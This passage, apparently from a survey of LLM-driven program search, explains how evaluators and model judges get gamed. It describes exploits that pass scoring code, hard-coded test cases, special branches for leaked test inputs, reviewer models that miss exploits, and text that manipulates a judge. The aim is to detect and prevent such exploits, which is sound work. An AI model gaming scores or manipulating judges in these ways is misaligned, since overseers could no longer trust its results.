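If a language model's grade counts towards selection, an overly generous grade can make up for weaker results elsewhere. If it is only used as a filter, a mistaken grade can let a complicated program through or remove a good one, but it cannot raise any score. The white paper's ablation experiments, which removed parts of AlphaEvolve to measure their effect, did not test model grading.

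Novikov and colleagues mostly rely on scoring by code. They contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, a system whose hypotheses and judging criteria are both written in natural language. They say that scoring by code lets a search continue for many steps.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, let a model supply the whole score. Their system, MADE, has a model split a vague request into requirements that a judge model can mark as met or not met. For a chart, the requirements might be that it is a scatter plot and that it has a title. The score is the share of requirements marked as met.

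On a software benchmark, MADE met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the strongest competing system. On a test of following complicated instructions, 95% of MADE's answers met every constraint, compared with 72% of single answers from the model that wrote its candidates.

These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about a long search. MADE kept four candidates at a time and ran for three rounds, so it had few chances to find the judge's weaknesses. On two of the four benchmarks, the judge's rating was also the reported result, so an answer that the judge overrated would have counted as a success.

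*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) compares a judge model's ratings of hypotheses with whether the hypotheses were true. The researchers could check this because the hypotheses were about results in two machine-learning benchmarks. When they evolved a strategy to get high ratings from the judge model, only 35–43% of the strategy's hypotheses were true, compared with 80–96% in the comparison sets.

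The judge's instructions explain part of the drop. The judge had to assess whether experts would find the hypotheses surprising, and the evolved strategy banned the two types of claim that were most often true. A second judge model also rated the optimised sets as more novel, but gave them lower marks for quality in all six comparisons, so their total score rose only slightly. A second judge can therefore expose part of such a problem, although this one also rewarded novelty.

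The code around a judge can fail too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that rewrote a judge model's instructions and kept the version whose ratings of code, from 1 to 5, came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring code recorded a 3 whenever it found no rating. Because 3 was near the average human rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as an improvement.

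Wahi also spent six rounds trying to improve a judge by rewriting its rubric. Progress stalled, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order of the judge's output. The evidence is limited because a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code directories, after being calibrated against engineers' ratings of the other 15.

### Models that look for exploits

A reviewer model checks whether a candidate deserves the score it received. In Vesper, a system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a separate agent reads a candidate's code after it passes evaluation and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not let flagged candidates become parents.

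Vesper's runs used two OpenAI models to write candidates. The cheaper one was the reviewer, even when the stronger one wrote the candidates. In some runs, the agents writing candidates could also look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the best valid score from two circle-packing runs in each condition. It leaves out scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer.

| Model writing candidates | Database of past attempts | Best score with reviewer | Best score without | Candidates per run, with and without |
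|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 and 742 |
| Stronger | no | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 and 452 |
| Cheaper | yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 and 90 |
| Cheaper | no | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 and 110 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but in their own figures the model's best valid score was never higher with the reviewer than without it. Reviewing used part of a fixed token budget, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. Two runs per condition are too few to show that the reviewer did harm.

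The reviewer kept out the totals above 10^10, but a simple upper limit on the score would have done the same. It also passed a packing that scored 2.63599, which probably gained its last few millionths from the checker's tolerance. A program can benefit from a tolerance without containing any code that looks like cheating.

Vesper's paper does not report how many flagged candidates were genuine exploits or how many exploits the reviewer missed. Even a good reviewer could easily miss one. In the stronger model's runs with the database, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates. If a run contained 92 exploits and the reviewer caught each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would miss at least one 99% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, it could miss no more than about one exploit in 1,800.

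If the reviewer misses an exploit that becomes a leading parent, it will probably miss many of the exploit's descendants too. The search then selects for exploits that both the scoring code and the reviewer accept. The reviewer may also reject valid methods that look strange, which are often what the user hopes to find.

Some other studies do report error rates. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) used language models to screen programs for graphics processors before testing them on hardware. The models were right 82% of the time about whether a program would compile, 80% about memory access and 73% about numerical correctness. The researchers had tuned each model on 30 programs, half of them faulty, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Because a hardware test follows, a wrongly accepted program only wastes a test. In Vesper, no further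 check follows the reviewer's decision.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examines why models miss exploits. Successful reviews usually quoted specific evidence, such as a hard-coded answer or error handling that hid a failure. In many failed reviews, the model relied on a user's acceptance of the solution or dismissed the exploit as poor engineering. More explicit instructions did not stop models from dismissing exploits this way. A reviewer might make the same mistake with the PRISM program that lost its memory limit and then caught the resulting error.

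Missed exploits are also hard to count. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, had people check every solution that a model or automated test flagged, and assumed the rest were honest. This gives a reliable count of false alarms but only a minimum count of exploits, because it omits any that no detector flagged.

A reviewer may also be open to manipulation, because it reads text that the candidate's author wrote, including comments and variable names. In the logic puzzle, the search found text that manipulated a model when this raised the score. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report any such candidate. Removing comments before review would make manipulation harder, although names and strings in the code would remain.

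Wahi recommends giving mechanical checks the final say. In Wahi's system, a change must pass both the mechanical checks and a model's review, so the model cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The model's errors can still block a good change or let through a bad one that the mechanical checks also miss. Nagda and colleagues used a similar combination of mechanical checks and model review for their evolved verifiers.

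Wahi's system sends the reviewer's objections back to the model that drafted the change, for up to three attempts. This feedback helps the model correct real faults, but Wahi warns that it can also lead to drafts that satisfy the reviewer instead of doing the task.

### How mathematicians watched their searches

People can also judge candidates, but at one minute each, 8,000 candidates would take 133 hours. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using human judgement during evolution as one defence against reward hacking. This is practical only when the search is small or people judge only a selection of the candidates. AlphaEvolve's users instead watch the results and change the evaluator between runs.

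Bäuerle and colleagues worked with in-house experts for nine months to develop an interface for this work, then observed the 11 outside mathematicians as they used it. The mathematicians ran an average of more than 200 experiments each. The researchers interviewed them, read their discussions with the AlphaEvolve team and logged their experiments.

The mathematicians rarely found exploits by reading code, because a program could be more than 1,000 lines long. Instead, they looked at the chart of scores, the objects the programs built and pictures of those objects. They checked whether gains were larger than chance or rounding error could explain. Many knew roughly what answer to expect. Some let a run continue to see whether a surprising result led to a family of good programs or was just a lucky configuration.

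These methods work well when an exploit produces an odd object or a sudden jump. A picture of a schedule with three transactions would reveal the exploit immediately, but an overlap of one millionth would be too small to see in a picture of 26 circles, so detecting it takes a calculation.

When the mathematicians found an exploit, they changed the scores or penalties or added a second metric as a cross-check, then restarted the search. They often began with short experiments and moved on to runs of several days once the evaluator seemed sound. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a paper from the study, states that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, also from the study, gives the mathematician the job of designing evaluators whose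 scores reflect the intended mathematics.

Users of the interface could apply two safeguards before starting a long search. In a trial run, they executed the starting program and the evaluation function in a sandbox and looked at the scores and pictures. A critique agent scanned the setup for patterns that had led to exploits in earlier experiments. The AlphaEvolve team had collected these patterns in a prompt.

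A trial run of the starting program shows how the evaluator handles a legitimate program, but that program is unlikely to exploit anything. A more demanding trial would include deliberately bad candidates, such as an empty schedule or circles with NaN coordinates. Wahi uses a related test called a *canary case*, which no legitimate program can pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. Problems with proven answers can also reveal cheating. Georgiev and colleagues recognised the exploit in their triangle-density experiment because the score was better than the proven optimum.

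Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critique agent was effective at finding common exploits before launch and that users found it helpful, but that exploits still commonly appeared during the searches. They do not count exploits with and without the agent, and they acknowledge that evidence for the effectiveness of their tools is limited. An agent that works from known patterns is also least likely to catch a new kind of exploit. The participants had no strict limits on computing, so they could find problems by running searches. This would be harder for users who pay for each search.

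### Whether repeated repair converges

According to *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, researchers in evolutionary computation often solve reward hacking by running the search, finding the exploit, changing the scoring and running the search again. A failed attempt in a simulation may waste little more than time.

This process of repairing an evaluator's loopholes is not certain to end, because a repair can open new ones. A participant in Bäuerle and colleagues' study said that asking the interface's assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code". A stronger model may also find loopholes that earlier searches never reached.

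*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training environments before a reinforcement learning run, yet still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another exposed the official solution in the project's version history. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks, so 305 is not a count of exploits, but the audits clearly missed many faults.

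Convergence depends a lot on the kind of repair. Lowering the tolerance in the equidistant-polygon problem could go on forever. Telling the guessing game's oracle more firmly to keep the function secret would probably have led to a similar series, with a new phrasing defeating each new instruction. Restricting the oracle to one-word answers removed every leak of that kind at once. Repairs that change what a candidate can submit, or what the evaluator can return, seem more likely to last than repairs that ban a particular trick.

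It is also hard to tell when to stop repairing an evaluator. With the evaluator that accepted incomplete transaction schedules, the winner had missing transactions in only 3 of 120 runs. After a failed repair, the next run would still have looked clean 97.5% of the time, and 40 runs in a row would have looked clean about 36% of the time. A better test is to keep every exploit the search has found and run the repaired evaluator on all of them. This checks that old loopholes stay closed, but it cannot detect new ones.

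### Rescoring after a repair

A repaired evaluator scores new candidates, but programs already in the population keep their scores from the old evaluator. If the search continues without rescoring them, the exploits that prompted the repair stay at the top and keep being selected as parents. In the transaction task, the stored 3-transaction program would still outrank every complete schedule.

Old scores can also hold back good candidates even when the population contains no exploits. Suppose a new safety margin lowers every sofa's measured area by 1%. A stored sofa still has its score of 2.200 from before the change. A new sofa that is 0.5% larger would have scored 2.211 under the old rule, but now scores 2.189 and ranks below the smaller one.

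Rescoring the population usually takes little compute. Ishibashi and colleagues store at most 25 programs, and rescoring all 25 at ten minutes each would take a little over four hours on one machine. In search mode, the user should also recheck the best construction found so far, because later candidates start from it.

However, the population may no longer contain the best genuine candidate. In CacheCraft's long run, an exploit displaced the valid program that the team later reported. If the system has logged every candidate, the user can rescore the log with the repaired evaluator to recover such programs, and can start a new run from one that passes. If every logged candidate is an exploit, the user has to start again from the original program.

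The same problem arises when a language model supplies part of the score, because a new version of the model can change the grades even if nobody edits the evaluator's code. The user should record which version gave each grade and rescore the population when the version changes.

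## Checking a winner after the search

A winning program's score is usually a little too high, even if the evaluator has no loophole, because a search that keeps the highest of thousands of scores tends to pick programs that scored well partly by luck. An *audit* is a new check of high-scoring candidates, separate from the scoring that selected them. The audit's errors played no part in choosing the winner, so on average they don't raise or lower its audit score.

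Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give an example. Suppose a new program is worse than the current one by an amount e, and the measured difference contains normally distributed noise with standard deviation e. The search keeps the new program only if the noise favours it by more than e, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the program appears better by 0.53e on average, although it is worse by e. Scoring it on new inputs would, on average, reveal the loss, but rescoring it on the old inputs may not.

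Hu and Tang measured this bias in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These loops evolved instructions instead of code, but the selection step was the same as in program search.

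A small audit is enough if the claimed gain is large. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Halving that error to 3 points would take about 256 questions, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The bias can also be small. *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) compares the first and final machine-learning programs from its searches. Across 611 pairs, the median gain was 3.21 points on the data that guided the search and 2.95 points on held-out data.

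### How a check loses its value

An audit stays independent only if its results don't influence the search. If a user discards each winner that fails, adjusts the prompt and searches again until a winner passes, the audit becomes part of the selection, and its errors also favour the final program.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves a limit on how much damage this can do. Suppose the check uses N randomly drawn inputs, the score on each input varies over a range B, and the search receives k bits of feedback in total. Then with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's measured score exceeds its true average by more than

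B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

The proof counts the programs that the search could have reached. With k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^(k+1) of them, and none depends on the inputs except through those answers. A standard inequality limits the chance that any one of these programs gets lucky by more than the stated amount, and adding up the chances gives the formula. With 530 inputs and β = 0.05, the guarantee weakens as follows:

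| Feedback given to the search | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10% of the range |
| 100 bits | 26% |
| 1,000 bits | 81% |

These are worst cases, and an ordinary search may do much less damage. But Gallego also proves that the formula can't be improved by more than a constant factor if programs can recognise individual inputs. In that case, a search can use one-bit comparisons to raise its measured score at this rate without improving its true average.

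Most evaluators return far more than one bit. Gallego's evaluator reported speeds on about three configurations in each of ten or more rounds. At 64 bits per speed, ten rounds produce 1,920 bits, and a guarantee of 10% would take about 67,000 configurations.

A user can slow the loss by having the audit report only pass or fail, and can avoid it by saving some inputs for a single final test. Choosing among several finalists also needs its own inputs. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) reports that, for every search strategy tested, picking the final program on separate validation instances gave larger held-out speedups than keeping the fastest program on the training instances. The chosen program's validation score is biased because it was used to make the choice, which is why FunSearch's developers tested their bin-packing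 rules on a third set of instances.

A check can lose its value even when the search gets no feedback from it, if the model learns the test inputs from the prompt. Gallego ran searches for fast programs on Apple graphics chips, then tested each winner once on a configuration the search had not measured. Three task descriptions revealed this configuration by mistake. Four of the winners contained a special branch for it, and all four passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, these branches disappeared. In one case, the winner's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times that of the starting program to 0.68 times.

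Sealed tests seem to be rare. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites a review of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. None came with a report of how much results varied between runs on a sealed test set.

### Running the winner again with independent code

Independent code can confirm that a winner's reported score is correct for the output it produced. This code should be based on the problem statement, not the evaluator, or it may repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Examples are the IBM team's count of scheduled transactions, the brute-force check of Nagda and colleagues' gadgets, and Agarwal's exact arithmetic for 26 circles.

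If the winner is a mathematical object, nobody needs to rerun the search program to check it. FunSearch's record cap set came from a `priority` function and greedy code. Its developers then studied the 512 vectors and noticed that 128 have no zeros, 256 have four nonzero digits and 128 have five. This pattern helped them write a short stand-alone function that lists the vectors directly. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains the function, and anyone can run it and test every pair without using FunSearch's code.

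A program meant for many inputs needs to be tested on cases beyond those used in the search. The evolved bug-repair programs that hard-coded their test cases would have passed those same cases no matter how many times they were rerun.

### Inputs the search never used

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place non-overlapping rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. An easy arrangement on an n × n grid uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum when n is a perfect square is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 2025, which is 45², that is 4,048 tiles for the easy arrangement and 2,112 for the best.

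AlphaEvolve had to write a function that takes n and returns a tiling. The team prompted it for a construction that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. The search found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the team tested one of them on every whole number n, it was optimal for some non-squares but inconsistent overall.

The score did not reward good results on other values of n, regardless of the prompt. The best construction for perfect squares also differs slightly from the one that works for every n, so success on squares did not guarantee success elsewhere. The program still answers the Olympiad's question about 2025, but it falls short of the goal in the prompt. Running the existing scoring code on other values of n was enough to show this.

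FunSearch's developers ran a test of this kind in 2023. They evolved bin-packing rules on five instances of 5,000 items, with item sizes drawn from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and tested them on instances of 10,000 items. They excluded rules that explicitly used the number of bins, because the rules had to work on instances of other sizes. Over ten runs, the evolved rules used an average of 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit.

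But the larger instances had the same distribution of item sizes. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) benchmarked five evolved rules on a much more diverse collection of bin-packing problems. According to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), many of the rules overfit and did poorly outside narrow groups of instances.

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) looks for difficult inputs during the search rather than after it. The system starts with five bin-packing instances. Every five generations, it uses an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, without a language model, to look for a distribution of item sizes on which the best current rule wastes the most space. Each distribution is described by 18 numbers. Half of them blend nine basic shapes, and the other half adjust details such as the shapes' width. The result must stay within a distance ε of one of the original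 instances. RAISE then adds the worst case to the test set and rescores the whole population.

The table shows the average waste on five types of distribution that the search had not used, for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. EoH and EoH-S are other systems that evolve rules with a language model.

| Rule | Bins used above the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.95% |
| EoH, trained on 5 instances | 4.78% |
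| EoH-S, trained on 128 varied instances | 1.83% |
| RAISE, starting from 5 instances | 1.67% |

The search for hard instances seems to account for much of the improvement. Removing it raised RAISE's average waste across all problem sizes from 1.95% to 3.60%. But best fit, a decades-old rule, still beat RAISE in three of the four settings with 1,000 items.

The 1.67% may also be slightly too low, because Liu and colleagues tried four values of ε and this figure comes from the one that did best on these test distributions. The other three gave 1.93%, 2.02% and 2.86%, so only two of the four beat best fit. It is also unclear how much the limit on distance matters. Waste rose to 5.96% when the team skipped the step that moves instances back within the limit, but only to 2.01% when they removed the limit in a different way.

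Gallego's graphics programs show why a final test needs inputs that the search did not measure. In 53 searches, the winner was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. One winner had a fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree the search had measured. It ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on degree 2, but 0.90 times as fast on degree 3.

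Nine of the 16 failures involved tuning to the measured configurations in this way. Three winners used a general strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes, and two gave wrong answers. The last two failures were harmless, because the starting program already used nearly all the available memory bandwidth and left no room for improvement. The cause of a failed test therefore needs to be diagnosed before anyone calls the winner an exploit.

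Eight of the nine tuned programs gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting program, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them. The choice of values also mattered, since grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed two programs that the models had tuned for powers of two. If the possible values form a short, well-known list, a model can write a branch for each. Gallego used one chip, one held-out configuration per task and mostly one search per task and model, so the 30% failure rate is only a rough guide to other searches.

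### What a proof settles

If a claim is mathematical, a proof can establish it for every input, not just the finitely many that tests can cover. Georgiev and colleagues combined AlphaEvolve with two other Google systems to prove results about *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points that contain a complete line in every direction. Each point has d coordinates, which are whole numbers modulo a prime p, and the aim is to find the smallest such set.

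For p = 3 and d = 2, there are nine points and four directions, with three parallel lines in each direction. Removing any two points leaves at least one line intact in every direction, so any seven points form a Kakeya set. Removing three always breaks every line in some direction, so seven is the minimum.

The team wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, and proceeded as follows:

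1. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that build a set for any given p. The evaluator scored them by the average size of their sets, relative to p, over many large primes.
2. If a program did well on a wide range of primes, the team asked Deep Think, a reasoning model, to derive a formula for the size of its sets and prove it.
3. The team compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes.
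4. In one three-dimensional case, AlphaProof turned Deep Think's proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

One of the three-dimensional constructions works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Its size is

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count gives the same number. Agreement at several primes makes an error in the formula unlikely but does not rule one out. Checking four primes would have been enough if the team had first proved that the size was a cubic polynomial in p, because a cubic has four coefficients.

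In four dimensions, the size is at most

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

plus an error that grows no faster than a constant times p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed that this error comes from a connection with elliptic curves. Without an exact formula, the comparison with computed sizes no longer worked, because a mismatch could be either the permitted error or a mistake in the proof. The argument was also too difficult for AlphaProof at the time, so the authors checked it by hand. They did the same in five dimensions.

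The new constructions have the same two leading terms as the best earlier ones and improve only smaller terms. In four dimensions, after simple changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's set matched a published construction outside a three-dimensional part of the space. The proofs establish that the constructions work, even if the improvement is small.

A valid proof has a major advantage over a test score because selection does not weaken it. If the proof checker is sound, a proof that passes after a million failed attempts is as strong as one that passes on the first attempt.

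A proof in Lean establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and any stated assumptions. Someone still has to check that the statement has the intended meaning, because Lean can't. If the statement required a Kakeya set to *meet* a line in every direction rather than *contain* one, a single point would qualify, and Lean would accept a correct proof of the useless result. Reading the definitions is usually much easier than checking the whole proof.

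The wording of a true statement also determines its scope. The three-dimensional result shows that a set of the given size exists for certain primes. It does not rule out a smaller set or cover other primes. Gallego's theorems are also formalised in Lean, but they assume two classical inequalities, and the theorem about inflated scores applies only if programs can recognise individual inputs.

### Tests before and after deployment

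A proof can't show that a scheduling rule will save computing power in a data centre, because the saving depends on which jobs arrive. Searches for such rules usually rely on simulators. Cheng and colleagues explain that a real system's code is often too large for the model's prompt, and that tests on the real system can be orders of magnitude slower. They warn that building inexpensive, faithful simulators of complex systems is "far from trivial". Measuring a rule's performance in actual use can reveal simulator errors shared by all earlier tests.

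The best-documented example is a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that Novikov and colleagues describe in their AlphaEvolve white paper. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines, can leave resources stranded, as when a machine has free processors but no memory left for another job. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks them. A poor rule can therefore waste resources but can't send a job to a machine without enough room.

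During the search, a simulator scored rules on past workloads. The team then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the rule already in production. After Google deployed the winner across all its data centres, measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. This is strong evidence if the measurements are sound, but Google is the only source for them. The white paper gives no margin of error and does not mention a group of machines that kept the old rule, so an outsider can't separate the rule's effect from changes in the workload.

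AlphaEvolve also improved a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks, a step in training Google's Gemini models. The search timed candidates on real chips, which avoided the simulator problem. It used half of the matrix shapes that Google's engineers had needed, and the team kept the other half for testing. Candidates could change only the division into blocks, not the mathematical operation, which protected the correctness of the result.

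Novikov and colleagues report an average speedup of 23% and a 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. The two figures are compatible if this operation took up roughly 5% of training time. The white paper does not give separate speedups for the training and test shapes, so readers can't tell how much of the gain carried over to new shapes.

AlphaEvolve edited low-level code in FlashAttention, a program that language models use to process their input. Such edits could easily make the code incorrect, so the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Random inputs can miss rare errors, but human experts also confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper reports that, in tests of one configuration, the main program ran 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. It does not say that Google put the code into use.

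In another search, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. The chip's designers validated the change, and Google included it in a forthcoming TPU. Design software used later in the process independently found the same simplification. This is further evidence that the change was correct, but it also suggests that the chip would have had the improvement without AlphaEvolve.

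In May 2026, Novikov and others on the AlphaEvolve team published an update with a longer list of results. They reported that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in designing TPUs and has put another of AlphaEvolve's unusual circuit designs into the next generation. In Spanner, Google's database, new rules for reorganising stored data cut write amplification (the amount of data written to storage relative to the amount requested) by 20%. The update does not describe the tests behind these results or how long the measurements lasted.

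Google also published the customer results in the update. It quotes a director at PacBio, a maker of DNA sequencers, who says that an AlphaEvolve solution makes the company's instruments more accurate. Google also reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its routing by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, but does not say whether FM Logistic measured that distance on the road or calculated it from planned routes.
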